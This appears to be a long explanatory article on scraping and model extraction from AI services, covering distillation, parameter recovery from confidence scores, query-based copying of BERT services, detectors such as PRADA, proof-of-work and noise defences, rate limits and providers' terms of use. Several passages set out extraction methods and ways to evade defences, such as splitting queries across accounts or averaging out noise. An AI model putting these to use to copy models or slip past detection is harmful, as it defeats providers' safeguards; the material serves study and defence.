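# Preventing scraping and data extraction from AI services, and how this differs from stopping model extraction

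## What scraping takes from an AI service, and what model extraction takes

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to language models that run on servers they control. Customers send in text and get text back, but they never receive the model. Scraping is the automated collection of data from a service without its operator's permission. Model extraction uses queries to reproduce the model's parameters or its behaviour. Companies respond to both with contract terms, usage limits, checks on accounts and browsers, and changes to what the answers contain.

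Scraping and model extraction overlap, because anyone who copies a model through its public service must first collect a great many answers, usually by machine. A scraper has to keep returning to the service because its answers may change, while someone who has finished copying a model no longer needs it. Slowing collection may therefore ruin a scraper's business but only delay the copying of a model.

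### The website and the API

Most people reach a model through a website or an app, which shows the model's answer along with features the company has added, such as source links or product cards. Software uses the API (application programming interface), which accepts a request and returns the answer as plain data. The company has to assess website visitors by their browser, network address and login, whereas API requests carry a secret key tied to a billing account, so an API customer can send thousands of automated requests without posing as a human reader.

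Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Before writing each token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 0. Raising the constant *e* to each of these powers and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of about 88, 12 and 0.6 percent. The logarithms of these probabilities are called log-probabilities. Someone reading a web page sees only the tokens the model picked, while an API that returns log-probabilities also shows how likely the top alternatives were at each step.

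Many recent models work through a problem in a reasoning trace (also known as a chain of thought) before answering, but users often get only a summary of it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) groups such choices under the term "interface profile", which covers what a caller may put in, what processing the provider applies, and what comes out. On the input side, for example, a provider may offer prefill, which lets the caller write the first words of the model's reply. Two companies could serve the same model through different interfaces, and the model would be much easier to copy through one than through the other.

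Developers usually make such a copy by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique itself is legitimate. AI laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive open-source licence. An authorised developer may also have access to the teacher's internal activations, whereas an outsider generally has only what the service returns.

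### Five things that "extracting data" can mean

Some collectors want the answers themselves. Brand trackers, for example, ask chatbots shoppers' questions and tell advertisers which products the answers recommend. A market for scraped answers has grown around such uses. Trackers want to see what an ordinary user would see, including citations and product cards, so they have a reason to use the website even where an API exists.

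Scrapers can also collect data from a chat service without prompting the model. Some services let users publish conversations at web addresses, and a crawler that finds these addresses can copy both the users' messages and the model's replies. This mainly harms the users, though the replies can also be used as training data.

Resellers want access itself. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described a grey market of relays, known as "transfer stations", that get round AI companies' regional limits. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also covers premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share among teams of developers. The agencies are concerned about distillation, but a reseller's client might only want help with emails.

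A different kind of extraction recovers training data. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training text, and a suitable prompt can make a model reproduce one, as researchers showed with ChatGPT in 2023. The passage may contain a person's name, address or telephone number. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard definition, which goes back to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2021: a text is extractable if some opening string leads the model to generate it exactly.

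Providers object to model copying on both commercial and safety grounds. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls it intellectual property theft, since the copier gets a capable model much more cheaply than its developer did. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to the models' abilities. Both firms have products to protect, and Google acknowledges that such copying does not typically put average users at risk.

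Researchers define model extraction in different ways. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, include the recovery of training data because the data are the source of what the model learned. They also include the recovery of hidden instructions that application builders write to steer a model. Another survey, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), likewise groups training-data extraction with the copying of a model's functions. Defenders have good reason to treat the two separately, because one leaked medical record is a complete loss, whereas one copied answer is worth almost nothing to someone training another model. A filter that blocks long verbatim passages would help prevent the leak but would not stop the copying.

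| Act | Who does it | What they take | Harm the provider claims | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer scraping | Brand trackers, sellers of answer data | Answers, citations, product cards | Computing costs without revenue; reuse of answers outside the product | The same questions over and over, often from many regions |
| Collecting shared conversations | Operators of web crawlers | What users typed and what the model replied | Exposure of users' private affairs | Bulk page requests with no prompts to the model |
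| Use or resale outside the paid terms | Relay operators and their clients, teams sharing a subscription | Access to the model | Evasion of regional limits and safeguards; users it cannot trace | Heavy use for the price of the subscription; new accounts at maximum use from the start |
| Recovering memorised training data | Privacy researchers, attackers | Passages from the training text | Leaks of personal or proprietary text | Prompts that push the model to continue or repeat a passage |
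| Copying the model | Rival developers, researchers | Answers, reasoning traces and log-probabilities to learn from | Theft of intellectual property; copies without safeguards | Large numbers of prompts aimed at a few valuable skills |

The last column is less dependable than it looks in a table. Each trace is a tendency, and honest customers produce several of them.

### Copying the numbers and copying the behaviour

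One of the two possible aims of model extraction is parameter recovery, which means working out some or all of the internal numbers set by training. Logits help because the model computes them directly from its final layer, so enough of them narrow down the possible values of that layer's parameters. Written text contains far less of that information. According to Zhao and colleagues, complete recovery remains impractical for models with billions of parameters, but partial recovery of key components is possible.

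Copying behaviour requires no knowledge of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues set out the procedure formally. The copier sends prompts x₁ to x_N to the teacher M, records each answer M(xᵢ), and then looks for the student M′ that makes this total as small as possible:

L(M′(x₁), M(x₁)) + … + L(M′(x_N), M(x_N))

Here L measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's. The formula doesn't require the two models to have the same size or design. A provider can influence only N, the number of answers a copier obtains, and M(xᵢ), what each answer contains.

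Zhao and colleagues classify both parameter recovery and the copying of behaviour as "functionality extraction", but the two need different treatment. A provider can withhold the logits used for parameter recovery and still have a product to sell, but it can't withhold the answers used to copy behaviour.

Distillation is one method for copying behaviour. In its simplest form, a student model imitates the text of a teacher model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a less direct method, in which a third model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's output from the student's, and the student trains until the discriminator no longer can. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a rival laboratory had used Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against a rubric. A student can learn from such grades instead of imitating text. Companies tend to call all of these methods distillation,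 and Google uses "model extraction" and "distillation attacks" for the same thing.

Their definitions of forbidden distillation also differ slightly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes it as systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. Anthropic's October definition of a distillation attack also requires the campaign to be covert and industrial in scale, which fits the organised campaigns of 2026. A small firm that trains on answers bought openly, under its real name, could fall under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. "Unauthorised distillation", meaning distillation without the permission of the teacher model's owner, covers both that firm and the covert campaigns.

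### Three customers with the same bill

A service might have three customers, each sending 10,000 prompts a day, or about seven a minute. A brand tracker asks 500 questions from each of 20 regions. A reseller passes on whatever its clients type. A rival developer submits 10,000 programming problems and stores the solutions.

The three customers make the same number of requests each day, so a rate limit, which caps the requests one account may make in a given time, affects all of them or none. When it does affect them, it does the least damage to the rival, the customer the provider is most worried about. If the service sets the limit at 5,000 requests a day, the tracker has to drop ten regions or report every second day. The reseller has to turn away half its clients' requests while those clients are waiting for answers. The rival can still collect its 300,000 solutions, but in 60 days instead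 of 30.

A day's traffic on this scale is already enough to be useful in training, but its value depends heavily on the content of the prompts. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained student models on sets of 10,000 prompts, 3,000 of them programming tasks, and estimates that replicating a model's capabilities takes a few thousand queries and tens of dollars. The dollar figure holds only for narrow skills and small students, not for a whole frontier model. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested one very small model that could solve only 3.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Training it on 10,000 mathematics prompts, with answers from an existing dataset rather than a live teacher, raised that score by 15.9 percentage points. Ordinary chat prompts mixed into the training set contributed no gain.

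All three customers make 300,000 calls in a 30-day month, so the content of their calls distinguishes them better than the volume does. Libon and colleagues separate a copier's query budget, the total number of calls, from its data budget, the number of distinct prompts available. The tracker uses 500 distinct questions in the month, and the rival uses as many as 300,000. Counting distinct questions is still an imperfect test, because a rival may resend a problem when the first solution was wrong.

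A single prompt provides very little evidence of model extraction. Jiang calls a distillation query indistinguishable from a legitimate one, and Anthropic's published example is a request for careful data analysis that any office might send. The company was alerted when variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Liu and Guo (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, also look at prompts in bulk. Their method converts prompts into numerical representations of meaning and compares a whole window of traffic with past benign traffic. It flagged every window made up entirely of extraction queries and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of benign ones. But when Khilar ran a test of this kind on weekly populations of real users from a public log of chatbot conversations, it raised false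 alarms 11.6 percent of the time, against a target of 1 percent.

A fourth customer, a bank choosing between models, could set off a false alarm by running a standard set of test questions through each one. Its traffic is repetitive, broad within one skill and automated, much like the rival's. In Khilar's experiments, harmless groups running a mathematics test set from three or ten accounts set off one detector in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, about as often as distillation did. The detector picks up a coordinated shift of topic but has no data on how the customer uses the answers, and only that use distinguishes the rival from the bank.

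The reseller is harder still, since its prompts come from ordinary users. Khilar gives a limit on detection in such cases. Suppose that a harmless group with the same pattern of queries turns up in one week out of ten, and that the provider will accept a false alarm in at most one week out of a hundred. A test that relies on queries alone can't tell the two groups apart, so if it caught the unwanted group more than one time in ten, it would also flag the harmless group often enough to exceed the one-in-a-hundred limit. The categories also overlap in practice. Anthropic found a relay network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so the rival may be one of the reseller's clients.

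Besides prompts, providers can examine payments, network addresses and account age, and they can also change the answers they send back. Libon and colleagues sort existing defences along these lines. Rate limits, monitoring and contract terms work outside the model and control who gets answers and how many. Output perturbation alters answers so that they stay useful to a reader but are poor training data for a student model. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, doesn't prevent copying but may later show where a student model's training data came from.

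These defences affect the three customers differently. A browser check on the website hinders the tracker, who wants the page as shoppers see it, but does not stop a rival with a paid API key. Identity checks affect the reseller, whose business depends on serving people the provider has not approved. Withholding the reasoning trace does not affect the tracker but deprives the rival of material to learn from, though the rival can still learn from the finished programs. Each measure that companies have adopted since 2016 therefore raises two separate questions: whose access it cuts off, and how much less useful it makes the remaining answers for training a model.

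## Copying models through prediction services, 2016 to 2022

Before the chatbots of the 2020s, companies sold access to much smaller models. By early 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller firm BigML ran prediction services. A customer uploaded a table of data, such as past loan applications and whether the borrowers repaid, and the service trained a model on it. The customer's software could then send in new cases and get predictions back. Google and BigML let customers charge other people for predictions from the customers' models. Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Google and Amazon did not let anyone download a trained model, so every prediction went through the service.

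In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that a paying user could work out a model from its answers. Four of the five services they reviewed returned a confidence score with each prediction, such as "will repay, 92.41 percent". The researchers tested their attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, and 1,485 queries, costing 15 cents, to copy one that predicts a person's income bracket. On BigML, they needed 1,150 queries to copy a credit-risk model. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. Anyone who needed more than 1,150 predictions from the BigML model could therefore save money by copying it first.

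### Solving for the weights

Amazon's models used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions. The model multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias (β), and converts the total z into a probability p:

z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Anyone who knows p can undo the conversion. Rearranging gives (1 − p)/p = e^(−z), and taking logarithms gives

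ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The user chose the features x and received p from the service, so only the d weights and the bias are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them, as long as no query repeats information from the others.

Suppose a lender's model has two features, income and debt, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Its hidden weights are 2 and −1, and its bias is 0.5. Three queries recover them:

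| Query (income, debt) | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. Copying the model takes three queries no matter how many loans the lender trained it on. Across the yes-or-no models that Tramèr and colleagues trained, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

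Neural networks give nonlinear equations, so the researchers solved them numerically. They copied a small network with 2,225 parameters using 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 percent of test cases. BigML's decision trees required another method, because a tree sorts cases into separate groups instead of computing a smooth formula. The researchers used the confidence score to identify each case's group. They mapped the tree's branches by varying one feature at a time and noting where the score changed.

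### What rounding and withholding achieve

An obvious defence is to return less precise scores. If the lender's service rounds to two decimals, the three scores become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the same calculation gives weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. That copy would make nearly all the same decisions as the original. Rounding to one decimal gives weights of 1.79 and −0.81, a noticeably worse copy. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used no scores.

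Without scores, the lender's service would answer the three queries with "yes", "yes" and "no", and many different models fit those answers. The copier can still look for the boundary where the answer changes. With income fixed at 0, the answer changes when debt reaches 0.5, and the copier can find that point to within a thousandth in about ten queries by halving the remaining range each time. A similar search with debt fixed at 0 shows that the answer changes at an income of −0.25. These two points determine the boundary line, so about 20 yes-or-no queries recover most of what three queries with scores did. They can't recover the overall scale of the weights, because doubling all three numbers leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged.

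Tramèr and colleagues measured a similar increase. Boundary searches on their yes-or-no models took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. They needed fewer queries when they trained a rough copy, queried the service about the cases where the copy was least certain, and trained again. This took 827 queries to reach more than 99 percent agreement with the original. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average for about 99 percent agreement. The researchers doubted that copying at this rate would save money over paying for predictions, so withholding scores could protect a model from customers who only wanted to avoid the fees. It offered less protection against someone who wanted to study a fraud detector to get past it.

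### How close a copy has to be

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguished three goals for a copied model. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the original's mistakes. Functional equivalence means that the two agree on every possible input. If the original gets 90 of 100 cases right and the copy gets all 100 right, the copy is 100 percent accurate but has 90 percent fidelity. That copy would suit a competitor with a product to sell, but a spammer who wants to know which messages a filter will miss needs fidelity.

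Anyone who had suitable inputs could make an accurate copy with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that read house numbers with 97.4 percent accuracy. They had the training images without the labels and asked the model to label only 250 of them. They trained the copy on those labels and on its own guesses for the remaining images, and it reached 95.8 percent accuracy.

High fidelity was much harder to reach by training. In a test on pictures of clothing, the researchers trained the copies with the same set-up as the original, including the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies still agreed with the original on at most 93.7 percent of test pictures, because tiny variations in the graphics chips' arithmetic changed the outcome of training. On random images, agreement fell to about 60 to 66 percent.

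To copy the model more closely, the researchers recovered its weights directly. They worked on networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit outputs zero until its input turns positive. As the network's input moves along a straight line, its raw scores change linearly, except for a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The change in slope at a bend reveals that unit's weights except for their sign, which takes a further step to find. The method needs raw scores with the full 64 bits of precision, which a service can withhold by rounding them coarsely. Researchers did not recover parameters from production language models until 2024.

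### Copying language services with nonsense

In the cases so far, the copier either had realistic inputs or faced a simple model. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019), the copier had neither advantage. BERT is a language model that Google released publicly, and companies built services by training it further on a particular task. The copier started from the same public model but had none of the service's training data.

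The queries were random words drawn from Wikipedia's vocabulary, with a little structure added for some tasks. For question answering, the researchers built a nonsense paragraph, picked words from it to form the "question", put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. A second version used real Wikipedia passages, with questions made the same way. The researchers then trained their own copy of BERT on the service's answers.

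| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no about a paragraph | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

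The third row gives F1 scores, which measure how much the words in two answers overlap, where 100 is a perfect match. On the yes-or-no task, the result rose to 72.7 percent when the copier spent about $516 on 50 times as many queries.

Withholding probabilities barely helped. When the service returned only its chosen label, the copies trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points lower. The copier started with a public model that already represented English well, and needed the service only to teach it the task. Krishna and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training a network from scratch. It scored 79.5 on question answering when trained on the service's answers to real questions, but only 55.9 when the questions were random words.

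Nonsense queries are useless to a scraper, who wants answers to genuine questions, so a filter that detects them defends only against model extraction. Krishna and colleagues built one that distinguished genuine queries from fake ones with about 99 percent accuracy, so that the service could give random answers to the fakes. They warned that the filter suits only tasks where genuine queries are hard to collect, and that a copier could design nonsense queries to fool it.

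They also tested a watermark, in which the service deliberately gave wrong answers to 0.1 percent of queries. After three passes through the data, a copy of the sentence-comparison model repeated 52.8 percent of those errors, compared with 2.8 percent for a copy trained on clean answers. The watermark can expose a stolen model offered to the public, but not one kept private.

### Two early defences

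The detector in *PRADA* (2018), by Mika Juuti and colleagues, looks for unnatural patterns in one client's queries. Many attacks of the time started with a few real pictures and then altered them in fixed steps to probe where the model changed its answer. PRADA measures those steps:

1. When a picture arrives, the model classifies it as usual.
2. The detector finds the most similar earlier picture in the same class, among those it has kept for comparison, and records the distance between the two.
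3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. The test gives a value W between 0 and 1, and the detector raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold chosen by the provider.

The method assumes that honest clients' distances roughly follow a bell curve and that copiers' distances do not. On a model for handwritten digits, PRADA needed 120 to 140 queries to detect two attacks that alter pictures and 5,560 to detect the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, and it raised no false alarms. On a model for traffic signs, it missed one attack, which took such large steps that its distances looked natural, until the researchers raised the threshold. With the higher threshold, PRADA frequently flagged an honest client that sent successive photographs of the same sign, as an approaching car would.

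A copier who knows the method can also add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten dummy queries for every attack query, and probably more in practice. Using several accounts seems to require far fewer queries. The test starts only after 100 distances, so a copier could split 1,600 queries among 16 accounts without triggering it on any of them.

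PRADA has a more basic problem with copiers who send only real pictures, since their queries contain no artificial steps. *D-ADD* (2025) demonstrated this by sending pictures of clothing to a digit-recognition model, and concluded that PRADA is unsuitable against such copying. PRADA has also worked poorly on language-model traffic. Liu and colleagues found that an adapted version missed more than a fifth of the windows that contained only extraction queries.

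Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed slowing down copying instead of detecting it. Proof of work requires whoever sends a query to solve a puzzle before the service releases an answer. The sender must find a string of characters that, when added to a challenge and run through a standard scrambling function, gives a result starting with k zeros in binary. The sender can find one only by trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the expected work. The server can check the solution in a single step.

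Security engineers had already used such puzzles against floods of requests. A puzzle of fixed difficulty, like a rate limit, slows all bulk users alike. Dziedzic and colleagues instead adjusted the difficulty to how much each client seemed to be learning about the model. The provider trains a panel of models on its own data (250 in the test with handwritten digits) and has them vote on each query. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals. The service adds up how much its answers have revealed to each client and compares that total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. It makes the next puzzle harder as the gap grows.

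For 10,000 digit queries, an ordinary customer's waiting time rose from 74 to 84 seconds, while a copier who sent unrelated photographs waited 21,283 seconds, or almost six hours. But the defence depends on copiers' queries revealing more about the model than ordinary customers' queries do, which isn't so when a copier has ordinary pictures of digits. In one such attack, the copier sent 8,000 of them, waited 67 seconds instead of 59, and produced a copy that was 99.5 percent accurate. Dziedzic and colleagues replied that suitable inputs may be hard to obtain, which is plausible for medical scans but not for everyday questions to a chatbot. A scraper who asks typical questions would also wait little longer than an ordinary customer.

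### Adding noise to the scores

Some services still return scores, and research on protecting them continues. In August 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed an alternative to banning suspicious accounts in *Caliber*. The provider adds random noise to the logits that a flagged account receives, while other accounts get the normal output. The same amount of noise lowers accuracy more in some models than in others, so the method scales the noise to the typical gap between a model's two highest logits. The provider can then choose a target, such as 75 percent of normal accuracy, and calculate how much noise is needed.

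At that setting, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 47.2 percent. Copies trained on its noisy scores reached 49 to 52 percent, compared with 60 to 61 percent for copies trained on clean scores. In another test, three small language models learned from a larger one's scores on multiple-choice questions. With clean scores, the small models gained between 3.1 and 7.0 percentage points. With noisy scores, the smallest still gained 2.3 points, while the other two ended slightly below where they started.

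A copier can ask the same question repeatedly and average out the noise. Repeating each question 16 times restored almost all of the copy's accuracy but took 16 times as many queries. If the service always adds the same noise to the same input, exact repetition no longer helps, but rewording the question may. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on free-form text, which is what chatbots mostly produce. The method also depends on another system to flag the right accounts, and an honest customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers.

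### Web scraping as a separate problem

Throughout this period, operators of ordinary websites used other tools against scrapers. A robots.txt file lists the pages an operator wants crawlers to avoid, although a crawler can ignore it. CAPTCHAs are small puzzles meant to be easier for people than for programs. Address blocking refuses requests from network addresses that have sent too many or caused trouble before.

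These tools try to keep out programs the operator has not authorized, so they did little to stop someone with a paid account from copying a model. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed no access controls. They copied the income model by sending Amazon about ten requests a second from a valid account, which is ordinary traffic for business software.

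## Terms of use, rate limits and the first copies of ChatGPT, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022, but did not sell the model behind it through an API until 1 March 2023. In the meantime, programmers who wanted ChatGPT in their own software wrote unofficial clients. These logged in with an ordinary user's account and sent prompts to the same internal address as the web page, so programmers could use the website like a free API. Within two weeks OpenAI tightened the site's bot checks, which the security company Cloudflare provided. Some clients then ran a real browser in the background to get past them.

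The official API cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), so small users had little reason to keep automating the website. The stronger GPT-4, released two weeks later, cost at least 15 times as much. A project called GPT4Free soon offered it for free by passing prompts through the websites of companies that paid OpenAI for access. These prompts reached OpenAI as ordinary paid traffic, so OpenAI's browser checks could not stop them. OpenAI threatened to sue the student who ran the project, according to the news site Tom's Hardware.

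### Three prohibitions

OpenAI also had its terms of use. In the version that OpenAI (2023) dated 14 March, users could not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also could not extract data or output by "any automated or programmatic method", except as the API allowed. Providers now generally rely on three prohibitions:

- The extraction ban forbids collecting data from the service by machine.
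- The training ban forbids using the answers to build other models, or at least competing ones.
- The circumvention ban forbids getting round rate limits and other protective measures.

Because of the API exception, the extraction ban applied to a script that sent 10,000 prompts to the ChatGPT website but not to one that sent them with an API key. OpenAI now covers the two uses in separate contracts. The *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, cover ChatGPT for individuals and ban programmatic extraction outright. API and business customers sign a Services Agreement, whose current version took effect on the same day, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. In the June 2025 version, OpenAI banned only extraction that the service itself did not permit.

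Anthropic divides its customers in the same way. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, forbid scraping and any access by bot or script without an API key. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* have no such rule, because API customers pay for automated access, but they require customers to help Anthropic verify their identity and what they use the service for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to both groups, and its current version took effect on 12 November 2026. The announcement, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

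Google spreads its rules over several documents. The April 2025 text of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids customers to develop models that compete with the Gemini API or with Google AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. The general terms for all Google APIs, dated November 2021, forbid circumventing usage limits. The May 2024 revision of Google's general Terms of Service forbids automated access that ignores instructions such as those in a robots.txt file.

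| Prohibition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Consumers: no programmatic extraction of data or output. API customers: none beyond what the service permits | Consumers: no crawling, scraping or harvesting, and no bots without an API key | No automated access against a site's machine-readable instructions (May 2024) |
| Training | No models that compete with OpenAI | No AI model without prior authorisation | No models that compete with the Gemini API or AI Studio (April 2025) |
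| Circumvention | No getting round rate limits, restrictions or protective measures | No bypassing protective measures, and no extra accounts to avoid detection or a ban | No getting round the limits set for each API (November 2021) |

The training bans vary in scope. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made two exceptions. Customers could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and to build models that classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models. The Services Agreement still has a "Permitted Exception". Google's general terms are broader than its Gemini API terms because they forbid training models on AI-generated content from Google's services. ConductAtlas points out that Google does not define precisely which outputs count as "AI-generated content".

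On paper, Anthropic's ban is the broadest, since the Usage Policy covers the training of any AI model. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is more lenient and allows customers to train tools that do not compete with Claude, such as sentiment classifiers and summarisers. But it also forbids "using Outputs as training targets". If a shop has Claude label 5,000 complaints as urgent or not urgent, then trains a small classifier on the labels, the classifier is a permitted tool, but the labels are Outputs used as training targets. A cautious shop would have to ask Anthropic for permission.

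### Which clause covers which act

A brand tracker that uses a script to collect ChatGPT's answers breaches the extraction ban. The operator of a crawler that copies shared conversations also breaches it if they agreed to the terms, which a visitor without an account may not have done. Whether courts would enforce any of these clauses is a separate legal question.

A reseller can stay within every rate limit without using the website, so providers have added rules on resale. Anthropic's current consumer terms forbid customers to "resell the Services", a phrase missing from the same clause in an earlier version. Its Usage Policy also bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. OpenAI forbids business customers to trade API keys, and its *Usage policies* (2026) tightened its rules again when they took effect on 20 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval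 Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that intermediaries now need OpenAI's approval to let other people use its models directly, while apps that only use a model for their own features do not.

None of the three prohibitions deals specifically with memorised training data. OpenAI's extraction ban would apply to a program that collected such data from ChatGPT, but not to a person typing prompts by hand. Google's wording fits memorised data better. Its February 2024 terms for the Gemini API, as archived, prohibited attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models, and by April 2025 Google had extended the prohibition to "underlying data or models".

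Copying a model's behaviour breaches the training ban. Recovering its parameters falls under a separate rule against reverse engineering, which all three companies have. OpenAI's *Business terms* at one point explicitly mentioned "model extraction or stealing attacks".

Providers can detect some breaches of these rules more easily than others. A scraper breaks the extraction ban on the provider's own servers, where the provider can log the requests and close the account. A rival with an API key may collect answers lawfully and break the training ban only later, when it trains a model on its own computers. The provider then has only indirect evidence, such as a suspicious resemblance between the rival's model and its own.

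### What a rate limit can hold back

Rate limits work without anyone having to prove a breach. A common method is the token bucket, in which a token is a permit to make one request, not a piece of text that a language model reads. Each account has a bucket that holds up to B permits. The service adds R permits per second until the bucket is full, and every request uses one. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses requests until it adds another permit.

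An account that starts with a full bucket can spend those B permits plus whatever arrives during the period. Over T seconds, it can therefore make at most

B + RT

requests. Take a limit of 60 requests a minute, so that R is 1 per second, and suppose the bucket holds 60 permits. In its first minute, the account can send 60 + 60 = 120 requests, twice the advertised limit. A smaller bucket prevents such bursts. Anthropic's API documentation describes a token-bucket rule and warns that 60 requests a minute may in practice mean one request a second.

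The size of the bucket hardly matters over longer periods, when RT is much larger than B. Someone with N accounts can make N(B + RT) requests, so every additional account adds the full allowance again:

| Period | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 120 | 120,000 |
| One hour | 3,660 | 3,660,000 |
| One day | 86,460 | 86,460,000 |

To hold 1,000 accounts to the daily total of a single account, the provider would have to limit each to about 86 requests a day, or one every 17 minutes. Many ordinary users would run into that limit. A provider that fears copying therefore has to find out which accounts the same operator controls. This became a central problem once copiers began to use many accounts.

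Providers can limit the number of requests or the number of tokens of text. A request limit protects the systems that receive and queue requests, and is simple to explain. A token limit is closer to the provider's costs, because long answers take more computing. Suppose each customer in the earlier example may receive 60,000 tokens a minute. The brand tracker, whose answers are about 500 tokens long, can collect 120 answers a minute. The rival, who wants programming solutions with explanations of 4,000 tokens, can collect 15. A token limit therefore slows the copying of long, detailed answers more than it slows answer scraping, but it also slows honest customers who need long reports.

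The provider also has to decide whether each limit applies per account or per network address. A limit per account stops one customer from crowding out the others and caps the damage if someone steals an API key, but it restrains a copier only if more accounts are hard to get. A limit per network address works where users aren't signed in, such as on a login page or a public page of shared conversations. But thousands of people at a university or on a mobile network may share one address, and a scraper can rent many addresses.

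Rate limits cap the number of queries a copier can send, but not the number of distinct prompts it has. Libon and colleagues consider good prompts expensive to produce at scale, so a shortage of them could limit a copier even when queries are cheap. Two groups of academics avoided that expense in March 2023.

### Alpaca buys its examples

Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford University announced their model on 13 March 2023 in *Alpaca: A Strong, Replicable Instruction-Following Model*. They started from the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, which Meta had released to researchers a few weeks earlier. LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They trained it to do so on examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was closely related to the model behind ChatGPT and which OpenAI already sold through its API.

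The researchers had the teacher write the questions as well as the answers:

1. They took 175 tasks that people had written for an earlier project, each with an instruction and a good response.
2. They showed the teacher a few of these and asked for a batch of new tasks in the same style, complete with responses.
3. They discarded new tasks that were too similar to ones they already had, and repeated the process until they had about 52,000.
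4. They trained LLaMA to produce the teacher's response to each instruction.

The API calls cost less than $500, or under a cent per example. Training took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100 at cloud prices.

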